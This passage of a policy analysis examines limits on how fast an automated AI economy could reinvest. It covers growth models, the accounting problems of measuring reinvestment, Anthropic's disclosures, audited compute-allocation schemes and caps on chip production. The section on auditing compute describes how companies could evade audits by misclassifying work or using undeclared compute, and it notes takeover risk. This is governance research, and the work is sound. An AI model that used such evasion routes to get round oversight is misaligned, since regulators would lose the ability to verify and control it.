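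Binder uses a second, simpler model to test how much this outside money matters. Investors put a fixed fraction of today's GDP each year into a new automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at the maximum rate. Total output doubles once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. Binder takes 13% of GDP as a rough ceiling on outside investment, because that is the share of GDP the US invests in physical capital. At 13%, the first doubling takes about five years. At 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year in the United States, the first doubling still takes only about twelve years.

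The effect is so small because the sector compounds. With a tenth of the outside money, it has a tenth as much equipment at any given date, but it needs only three and a third more doublings to catch up. The formula for the time to the first doubling is

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

where *g* is the automated sector's growth rate, *f* is outside investment as a fraction of GDP, and *k* is the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The fraction *f* appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold cut adds at most 2.3/*g* years. If the sector grows at 0.6 a year, that is less than four years.

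The growth rate *g* also appears outside the logarithm, where a reinvestment cap would have its effect. Binder assumes that the automated sector reinvests everything. If it could reinvest only 8.7%, *g* would fall to 8.7% of its value under full reinvestment. The table shows how long the first doubling would take with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 and the ratio of capital to net output which that rate implies. These times are shorter than Binder's partly because Binder uses today's higher ratio of capital to output.

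| Share of its own net output the automated sector reinvests | Outside investment of 13% of GDP | Outside investment of 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 years | 8.6 years |
| 8.7% | 7.4 years | 65 years |

Limiting only reinvestment or only outside money delays the first doubling by about five or six years, while limiting both delays it by more than 60. Without a limit on outside money, investors can buy the machines that the automated sector may not buy for itself. At 13% of GDP a year, they could pay for the doubling in under ten years even if the sector reinvested nothing. If the limit applies only to outside money, the sector can build up from almost any starting point by reinvesting. The exact figures depend on a very simple model, in which the old economy doesn't grow and can supply anything the automated sector needs, but the conclusion that a limit should cover both sources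 of money doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### When machines can pay for their own expansion

The automated sector in Binder's simple model can finance its own growth from the first day. In reality, automation may need other people's savings for a period. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when that period ends.

The model economy has three sources of income: human labour, ordinary capital, and "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do people's work but that investors can buy and multiply like machines. The people who earn each kind of income save some fraction of it. Maintaining existing automation and extending it to new tasks at some minimum pace has an ongoing cost. Breakaway occurs when savings from capital and artificial labour cover that cost without workers' savings.

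Suppose output is 100, of which human workers earn 40 and machines of both kinds earn 60. Repairs cost 18 a year and extending automation costs 4, for a total of 22. If the machines' owners save 40% of their income, they have 24 to invest, which covers the total, so automation has broken away. If they save 30%, they have only 18, and the other 4 must come from workers, who could provide it by saving a tenth of their wages. In this example, breakaway requires the owners to save at least 37% of their income.

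Breakaway can therefore happen while people still do much of the work, if machines earn enough and their owners save enough of their income. Even an almost fully automated economy may not reach it if the owners consume most of their income or the last tasks are very expensive to automate. Before breakaway, automation slows itself because replacing workers reduces the wages they save from, but afterwards falling wages no longer threaten the supply of investment.

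Edhan and Hellman also conclude that breakaway, once begun, lasts if each further step of automation raises the amount saved from machine income by at least as much as it raises the cost of continuing. This can happen even when the step makes the economy less productive. In the example, suppose another step cuts output from 100 to 99 but raises machine income from 60 to 63. If the machines' owners save 40% of that income, they have 1.2 more to invest. Steady or falling output would therefore not prove that automation had stopped financing itself.

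Breakaway seems more useful as a warning sign than as a threshold for setting a cap. Once machines can finance their own expansion, restricting outside investment is no longer enough to stop it. One could infer from the model that a cap should be just low enough to prevent breakaway, but Edhan and Hellman propose no cap and do not estimate where any real economy stands. Breakaway requires only that machines pay for upkeep and a minimum rate of progress, which could be quite slow, so an economy could pass the threshold without growing explosively. The minimum rate is an assumption in the model, and a regulator would have to choose one. An economy kept below the threshold could still grow fast if workers, foreign investors or a government supplied the missing money, and Binder's simple model suggests that a little outside money can have a large effect.

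### When the rate is a strong lever

The reinvestment rate affects growth most once automated production makes up most of the economy. The growth of automated production then depends on what its owners do with their output, because nobody else is rich enough to replace the investment that a cap forbids. If automated output were 20 times that of the rest of the economy, outsiders who invested 13% of their own output would add investment equal to less than 1% of automated output. Cutting the reinvestment rate from 50% to 8.7% would then lengthen the doubling time from 21 months to ten years, as long as the regulator kept lowering the cap as technology improved.

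At the beginning, a cap on how much AI-controlled output is reinvested would do little to slow growth. If automated production is only 1% of the economy, outsiders investing 13% of GDP supply 13 times its entire output, so it hardly matters how much the sector itself reinvests. Shortages of machine tools and builders also limit growth in these years more than any cap above 50% would. But governments would probably find it easiest to impose a limit early, before the owners of automated industry became rich and powerful. To be effective, an early limit would have to cover all investment in automated production, whoever paid for it.

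## Could the reinvestment rate be measured and reported?

A regulator could probably measure how fast automated industry was growing, but would find it much harder to measure the share of output being reinvested. The regulator would have to decide which output machines made, value it, add up what the owners spent on new capacity, and subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Accountants and statisticians already do versions of these steps. But people can honestly disagree about how to do each one, and a cap would give owners a reason to pick the answer that gives the lowest rate.

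### Which output is AI-controlled?

In a fully automated economy, all output would count as automated. Until then, most firms will mix people and machines. At a car maker, for example, robots might weld and paint while people fit the interiors. A regulator could count all of the firm's output once machines did more than, say, 90% of the work, but the firm could stay exempt by keeping some people on the payroll.

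Another option is to count output in proportion to the value added (sales minus purchased inputs) that doesn't go to wages. If the car maker adds 100 units of value and pays 40 in wages, 60 units count. But an oil refinery would also score high, because refineries have long needed few workers relative to their equipment. The test could also understate automation. If the people who could do the last few human tasks were scarce and well paid, wages could remain a large share of costs while machines did nearly all the work. Edhan and Hellman's model separates AI and robots that do people's work from ordinary capital, but company accounts don't.

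A simpler approach would be to count whole industries, such as chipmaking, robotics and power for data centres, regardless of who does the work. This would burden some ordinary firms but leave less to argue about.

### What is the output worth?

Market prices are a good guide to value when a firm sells to unrelated buyers, but a group that makes robots in one company and uses them in another sets the price itself. Suppose a group makes consumer goods worth 100 and robots that would sell for another 100 on the open market, and it keeps all the robots. Ignoring wear, its reinvestment rate is 50%. If the robot-making company charges its sister company only 60, the group's recorded output is 160 and its rate is 37.5%, though it has built the same number of robots.

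Tax authorities face the same problem and usually ask what unrelated firms would have charged. That works less well if a few groups make nearly everything for themselves, leaving no outside sales for comparison. Profit-shifting by multinationals inflates Ireland's measured output so much that Binder left it out of the international comparison of growth rates.

Falling machine prices make the reinvestment rate hard to measure even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose an economy spends 60 units on consumer goods and 40 on robots, and the price of robots then halves. If it still spends 40 on robots, it gets twice as many. The reinvestment rate is still 40% at current prices, but at last year's prices it is 80 out of 140, or 57%. A cap set at current prices therefore allows more physical reinvestment whenever machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Fixed prices avoid this, but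 after a few years they give machines far too much weight, because robots are still counted at their old, higher price.

### What counts as new capacity?

A truck can deliver groceries or iron ore, and a household robot can cook or work in a factory. The regulator could classify machines by type when a factory sells them, but owners could then buy household robots and use them for industrial work. Classifying machines by use would prevent this, but someone would have to track each machine for as long as it operates.

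Chips are an extreme case because a data centre can switch them to different work within hours. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing money in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on research and development. The company could change that split without buying or selling any chips.

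It is also unclear whether research counts as spending on capacity. American company accounts generally treat research as a running cost, while national accounts treat it as investment because its results stay useful for years. Suppose a firm sells AI services for 100 units in a year and uses up 50 units of purchases, including 30 units of rented computing for research. It also buys 15 units of new servers, while its existing equipment loses 5 units of value and its past research loses 10.

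| | Research as a running cost | Research as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Research the firm produced for its own use | not counted | 30 |
| Purchases used up | −50 | −50 |
| Wear on equipment | −5 | −5 |
| Lost value of past research | not counted | −10 |
| **Net output** | **45** | **65** |
| New servers, less wear | 10 | 10 |
| New research, less lost value | not counted | 20 |
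| **Net spending on capacity** | **10** | **30** |
| **Net reinvestment rate** | **22%** | **46%** |

Both figures are defensible. The 22% figure suits a limit on physical growth because it covers chips, power plants and robots. But the firm could then spend freely on designs that made each robot twice as productive. Using 46% would cover that spending too, but would make the limit partly a limit on research, including research into medicines. Casper (2025) describes a similar difficulty in AI regulation. Development cost and compute are attractive measures for deciding which models to oversee, but they are practical only with clear accounting standards, and several ambiguities about what to count are unresolved.

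### How much is replacement?

Companies estimate wear by assuming how long their equipment will last. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2023, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025. A company with $12 billion of servers would report $3 billion of wear a year if it assumed a four-year life, and $2 billion if it assumed six years. If it bought $5 billion of new servers in a year, it could therefore report net investment of $2 billion with the shorter life or $3 billion with the longer one. Assuming a shorter life lowers reported profits, which currently discourages companies from exaggerating wear. Under a net cap, it would also allow them to build more.

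Company accounts also value wear at the price the owner originally paid. If a server cost $30,000 and an equally capable one now costs $10,000, writing off the old server would let the owner buy three replacements without showing any net investment. National statisticians avoid this by valuing wear at current prices, and a regulator could require the same of companies.

### What official statistics offer

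National statistics already include most of the data needed to calculate a reinvestment rate. In the United States, the investment accounts show spending on computers, industrial machinery, buildings, software and research. The fixed-asset tables contain estimates of how much capital each industry holds and how much of it wears out. Binder's growth estimates use these and the input-output tables.

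These statistics are published too late to be used to control such an economy. The table assumes that output doubles every year and shows how much it would grow between the middle of the period each release covers and the release's publication date.

| US statistic | Typical delay | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly investment accounts | 2–3 months | about 15% |
| Annual fixed-asset and summary input-output tables | about 15 months | 2.4-fold |
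| Detailed input-output tables for 2017, published in 2023 | about 6 years | more than 60-fold |

Electronic invoices could help statisticians measure reinvestment faster. Since 2019 Italy has routed nearly all business invoices through a government system, so its tax authority can see sales between companies within about two weeks. A regulator with similar data could track machinery purchases about as quickly.

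A gap in coverage would be harder to fix. The accounts classify spending by type of asset and by the buyer's industry, so they can't be used to tell whether people or machines made the goods. The US Census Bureau's monthly figures for data-centre construction, for example, cover the buildings but not the chips inside, which are worth far more.

### Estimating the rate for today's AI industry

The AI industry is the closest thing to a test case, though very little of its output is strictly AI-controlled because people still do much of the work. Its best-documented company is Anthropic, which published detailed accounts in October 2026 when it applied to list its shares.

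EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, so the compute and infrastructure expense equaled more than half of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $17.0 billion. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You of the research group Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, which Rijo says run over the next two decades.

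| What counts as spending on capacity | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for research, first half of 2026 | more than $4.5 billion | more than 27% |
| All compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| All compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly 59% |
| Commitments, spread evenly over 20 years | $45 billion a year | 66% of revenue at the third-quarter pace |

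None of these is a true reinvestment rate. They compare spending with sales rather than net output, and much of the spending is rent. Rent pays for electricity, staff and the landlord's profit as well as for chips, and the landlord records the chips as its own investment. If rent doesn't count, Anthropic's rate could be close to zero even while its suppliers build data centres because of its contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. As it moved from renting to owning, its measured investment would jump even if it used the same number of chips.

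The sensible way to estimate a rate for the whole industry is to treat AI developers and their landlords as one firm, so that the rent cancels out. The firm's spending on buildings and equipment can then be compared with what outside customers pay for AI. No filing gives either total, but a rough calculation is possible. At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta forecast about $500 billion of combined capital investment for that year. If customers spend on AI at five times the rate they paid Anthropic in the third quarter, or about $340 billion a year, those three companies would be investing roughly one and a half times the whole industry's revenue.

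The factor of five is a guess, and some of the $500 billion pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. But the total leaves out Microsoft, Oracle and the companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The industry's gross reinvestment rate is therefore probably near or above 100%, though a precise figure can't be justified. The net rate would be lower, because AI chips lose value quickly.

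### Why a cap on reinvested earnings would miss most of the spending

An industry can invest more than it earns by using money from outside it. The cloud companies use profits from advertising, retail and older software, and developers sell shares and borrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs, nearly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

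A cap on the share of profits that a company may reinvest would miss all this money. It would also depend on accounting details unrelated to growth. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so it had no operating profit for a cap to apply to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts, but also to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

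A rule that covered all spending on capacity, however financed, would have to include leases and long-term contracts, or companies would avoid it by having someone else own the machines. It would also need an exemption for new firms, since a company building its first factory has no output and therefore an infinite reinvestment rate. Applying the rule to a whole industry would avoid that problem, but the regulator would then have to divide the allowance among competitors.

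### Counting machines instead

Physical counts avoid most of the problems with prices and ownership. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing is comparatively easy to verify because inspectors can measure it by operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and because only a few companies have large amounts of it.

Epoch AI publishes the best-developed series. Its October 2026 post, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The following month, Epoch estimated that the total capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. The estimates differ partly because the first covers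 new sales and the second covers the accumulated stock, and partly because they use different units. Newer chips improve more at some tasks than at others, so a regulator would have to choose which task to measure.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it). Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the model repeats the calculation with different plausible values and gives a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Growth rates may be more reliable than levels, because an error that recurs every quarter largely cancels out. A government could require chip makers to report their sales instead of relying on such estimates.

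Power use is easier to check. Utilities meter large customers, and a building that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. But each generation of chips does more work per unit of electricity. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, computing could grow by 40% a year without using more power.

Robots are the hardest to count usefully. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, bringing the number in use to about 4.7 million. The number in use depends partly on the federation's assumption that every robot works for 12 years and is then taken out of service. A small arm that packs biscuits also counts the same as a humanoid that can do most factory jobs.

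Physical measures show how fast capacity is growing, but not what share of output was reinvested. They are still a useful check on declared accounts. If a company declares a net reinvestment rate of 10% when the maximum growth rate is 0.8 a year, its stock of machines should grow at about 0.08 a year. If inspectors find it growing at 0.24 a year, the company has underreported its spending, brought in outside money or found a much cheaper way to build machines, and a regulator would want to know about any of these.

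### What companies must already report

Companies listed in the United States must publish their capital spending and their main commitments every quarter or year, but private companies do not have to. Much of what outsiders now know about Anthropic's finances came out only because it decided to sell shares to the public.

European rules require more reporting on energy. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year, but not which chips they run, for whom, or for what purpose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing and energy used in training and give this information to regulators on request. This documentation covers individual models rather than a company's total capacity, and the public doesn't see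 it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to report how they divide their computing power or how much capacity they are adding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. If so, California may be a good place to test new kinds of disclosure.

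Two proposals would fill part of the gap. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) asks developers to publish the compute used to train each model, which they already know. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would help us understand the intelligence explosion more than the industrial one. Neither would show how much of an automated factory's output goes into building more factories.

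Someone also has to check any report. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SB 813, a California bill under which the state would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used AI credits paid for by OpenAI to investigate a hack. An auditor that needs costly access to a company's products to check it can come to depend on that company.

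### Auditing a share of compute

The closest thing to a worked-out plan for auditing a reinvestment rate comes from people trying to slow AI research, who want to know what share of a company's computing goes into making AI more capable. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. A week later, Larsen and Dean, Lifland's colleagues at AI Futures Project, published a detailed design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

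Dean and Larsen (2026) explain on the proposal's website that the scheme starts with each company logging all the computing it uses in a database, measured in hours of chip time. For each research job, the company would record the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the code and data involved, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer traffic, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it was later used in training. It would also keep transcripts unless the customer had an agreement against it.

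Some existing systems don't record even basic facts about the chips they use. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about one of the university's computing clusters, explains that the cluster's logs record whether a job used a chip but not which model. Nobody could convert such a log into H100-equivalents with any accuracy.

Next, the company would convert all chip time into a common unit and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. "Capabilities" work would include anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company would separately estimate how much of its computing was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. Another 2% serves customers but produces data that the company later trains on, so it also counts towards capabilities. Other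 work serving customers takes 19%, screening for misuse 4%, and other research 4%, while 7% is idle.

The company would then publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work. The sample would be weighted by compute, which would make it risky to mislabel a large project. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, then move them into financial disclosures or another channel where misreporting carries real penalties.

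Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Lifland divides this job into confirming that the company uses its visible computing as it says, and making sure it has no other computing elsewhere. The second task is hard because facilities may be undeclared, and it is harder still when one country has to check another.

With these disclosures in place, Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities research at a fixed share of compute and let companies use the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the extra year to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

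Classification is the scheme's weak point, as it would be for factories. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to evade it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could defeat the basic version of their audit by misclassifying work or using computing outside the audit. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

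If that means six percentage points, a company could report 15% while using 21%. An error that size would undo much of the slowdown from a tight cap on physical reinvestment.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests an alternative that avoids some of the classification. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, which would discourage them from passing off work they wanted to keep from rivals as safety research. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether the research was genuine.

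### From data centres to factories

Much of this design would work for physical production. Owners of automated factories could log every machine they made, with its buyer and intended use, and auditors could examine a random sample weighted by value. Household robots that are later used in factories could have a category much like the one for customer data that is later used in training. Unused machines would need a category like the one for idle chips, because an owner could stockpile them and switch them all on when the cap expired. Reports every two weeks would be frequent enough, since an economy that doubles in a year grows by less than 3% in that time.

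The preference for counting too much would also apply here, so a regulator could treat every truck, robot and power station as new capacity unless its owner showed that it served consumers. Or it could set a minimum share of output that must reach households, following the approach of Lifland and colleagues. Food, homes and medical care are easier to recognise than the many goods that might help build a factory. But the rule would have to count only goods that households received, because owners could otherwise fill warehouses with them.

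A share of compute is much easier to calculate than a share of output. Every job in a data centre uses chip time, so with an agreed conversion between types of chip, the shares add up to 100% without any need for prices. A factory economy makes steel, bread and robots, which have no common unit except money, so calculating shares of its output involves disputes about how to value each product.

A regulator could avoid relying on prices by measuring the share of all robot-hours that goes into making productive equipment, including the mining and steelmaking behind it. If 30% of a mill's steel went into new machinery, 30% of its robots' hours would count. Input-output tables already support such tracing, though they would need far more frequent updates. The measure would still be imperfect because some goods need more equipment per robot-hour than others, but owners couldn't change it by adjusting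 their internal prices.

Even a perfectly audited share does not show how much compute goes to research in total. A developer that kept capabilities research at 15% of its compute could still double the compute used for that research every year by doubling the number of chips it owned. A cap on research's share of compute therefore slows AI progress more reliably if something else limits the growth in chips.

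## Could limits on chip production hold back the rest?

Chips are probably the easiest part of an automated economy to limit, because every automated worker needs computing and very few companies can make the chips. A cap on the number of chips could restrain factories, robots and AI research all at once. But a cap on new chips alone may come too late. By Binder's central estimate of how much computing an automated worker needs, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could already replace about as many workers as the United States has.

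### From lithography machine to data centre

Advanced chips are made with machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sells a few dozen a year. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make advanced logic dies.

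A logic die for AI also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. No other company can yet package AI chips at a similar scale with as few defects (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packages them about 8 weeks before. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. So a cut in chip production would affect data centres within about half a year.

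The last column of the table shows how much of the 2025 supply went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share used for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | no estimate |
| Advanced logic | TSMC (about 90%) | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90% |

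Given these shares, a cap on packaging or HBM would fall almost entirely on AI, while a cap on advanced logic would also affect phones and laptops. But packaging is easier for others to copy. Live in the Future's *AI & Computing*, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that Google and Amazon were evaluating a rival packaging method from Intel in 2026 and that SK Hynix was testing it with its memory. EUV machines are much harder to copy, so a limit on them would probably last longer but affect more people.

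Packaging capacity is also quicker to expand than logic capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. TSMC broke ground on its first logic plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14%. Memory has been in short supply across the industry since 2025, because making high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, takes up factory space that could otherwise make ordinary memory for phones and computers.

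Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% because memory had become so expensive, according to a Russian news report (CNews, *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*, 2026). The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Demand for the text AI models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026).

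The memory shortage works like an accidental quantity cap, yet the AI computing power added each quarter still grows about 2.5-fold a year (see the previous section). AI companies can usually outbid makers of cheap phones for memory, so a general limit on memory would raise the price of ordinary electronics before it slowed AI much. An effective limit would have to apply specifically to HBM.

### China's own supply chain

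A cap that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands enforced would currently restrict China too, because China's chip industry still depends on foreign suppliers. Memory is the clearest weakness. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, sells its own brand of HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) summarises research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Stewart also summarises trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

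China's dependence on foreign chips is shrinking. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was about seven times that of a year earlier. Much of the increase came from higher prices, though CXMT also credited new capacity. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the same newspaper, reports that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of memory and that Huawei expects its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designs to largely replace Nvidia's and AMD's in China.

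Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography remains the biggest gap in China's chip production. The newsletter TechSoda, citing a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese laboratories have reverse-engineered parts of the technology. They would still be a long way from having a factory full of reliable EUV machines. Chinese manufacturers can make AI chips with older lithography, but they get fewer working chips from each wafer, and each chip is less powerful.

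American export restrictions have given China a strong reason to close these gaps. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that investors bought shares in Chinese chip suppliers because they expected tighter restrictions to send developers to domestic products. A cap that China hadn't agreed to would probably have the same effect.

### Why count chips instead of spending?

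A limit on spending would barely affect chips, because they are a small part of what an automated economy has to build. Binder's figure of one $425,000 server for about 130 workers works out to roughly $3,300 of data-centre equipment per worker. The other equipment, buildings and public infrastructure in Binder's model come to a little over $200,000 per American worker. So computing is about 1.5% of the total, and chips are about half of that.

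If a share cap forced owners to halve their reinvestment, they could still buy every chip they wanted and make the whole cut in buildings and machinery. They would probably prefer this, since chips can also be used for AI research. A regulator could instead limit the share of spending that goes to chips, but the limit would have to be around 1%, and at that level a small accounting error could double the number of chips.

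A cap on the number of chips differs from other caps because nothing else can do the chips' job. A robot can't work without computing, however cheap its body was. If the amount of computing is fixed, and each automated worker needs a fixed amount of it, the number of automated workers is fixed too, and computing becomes the scarce input that labour is now. Owners could give each worker more machinery, but each addition would raise output by less than the last, as happens with human workers today.

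In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a Chip Production Moratorium, which would stop all new production of AI chips worldwide. They argue that this avoids many of the usual problems of checking compliance with an AI agreement, because chip plants are few, expensive and fragile, and rival states could easily see whether they were running. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted early enough, even without controls on existing chips or on research.

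Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready the necessary tools are. They see no technical obstacle to watching for new plants or confirming that a plant has shut down. They expect it would take significant effort to control equipment and materials, or to inspect a working plant to check that it makes only a permitted number of chips. A complete halt is therefore easier to check than a cap that allows some production, though it would cost far more.

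### The chips that already exist

A halt in chip production would leave the existing chips running. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. If each eight-chip server can replace 130 workers, those chips could replace about 330 million people.

The 20.2 million figure comes from Epoch AI's data, which counts H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, about 800,000 Google chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means that the chip performs every calculation in full.

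On that measure, an H100 performs about 2 petaFLOP/s, or 2,000 trillion operations per second, so a server with eight of them performs about 16. Binder credits the server with 30, which is close to the peak Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Most AI work can't use this shortcut. Binder's assumptions about workers are otherwise the same. A brain needs 1 petaFLOP/s, and a person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one worker takes 0.23 petaFLOP/s on average. With the dense figure of 16 petaFLOP/s, a server replaces about 70 workers instead of 130, and 20 million H100-equivalents replace about 170 million.

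That total covers chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, and Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), gives a total of 17.1 million. The stock has grown quickly since. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimates that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, about 50 million H100-equivalents would have been sold by the end of 2026, enough to replace around 450 million workers.

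All these totals depend on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing a brain needs. The table is based on the stock of 20 million and on the assumption that his range of four orders of magnitude extends a hundredfold above and below his central estimate.

| Computing needed per worker | Workers the stock could replace | Data-centre equipment per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times less | 17 billion | about $60 |
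| Central estimate | 170 million | about $6,000 |
| 100 times more | 1.7 million | about $600,000 |

The calculation's results range from enough existing chips to replace every worker on Earth several times over to too few to staff a large city. Raw speed may be a poor guide to how much work a chip can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues that memory and the connections between chips matter too. The calculation also assumes that AI can already do these jobs about as efficiently as a brain. Owners would also have to divert the chips from current uses such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements.

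### What a cap on new chips would do

If the central estimate is right, a cap on new chips would do little for years. Suppose automated industry begins with the equivalent of 5 million workers and doubles every year. The 2025 stock of chips could support five doublings before computing ran short. Automated industry would then have the equivalent of 160 million workers, about as many as the United States has now.

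If each worker needs 100 times more computing, a cap on new chips would bind from the start. But computing would then cost about three times as much per worker as all other equipment and buildings combined, so the economy would grow much more slowly even without a cap. The cap would therefore work best in the case where it is least needed to slow industrial growth.

More efficient software would also weaken the cap over time. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that decline comes from better chips and price competition, which wouldn't help owners of a fixed stock of chips. But if software alone each year halved the computing an automated worker needed, the same chips could run twice as many workers each year, and the automated workforce could keep up with an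 economy that doubled annually.

However, AI chips wear out. They usually last several years, though how many is disputed, so a complete halt in production would eventually shrink the stock. A cap that allowed replacements would not, and owners would replace old chips with much better ones unless the cap counted computing power instead of chips.

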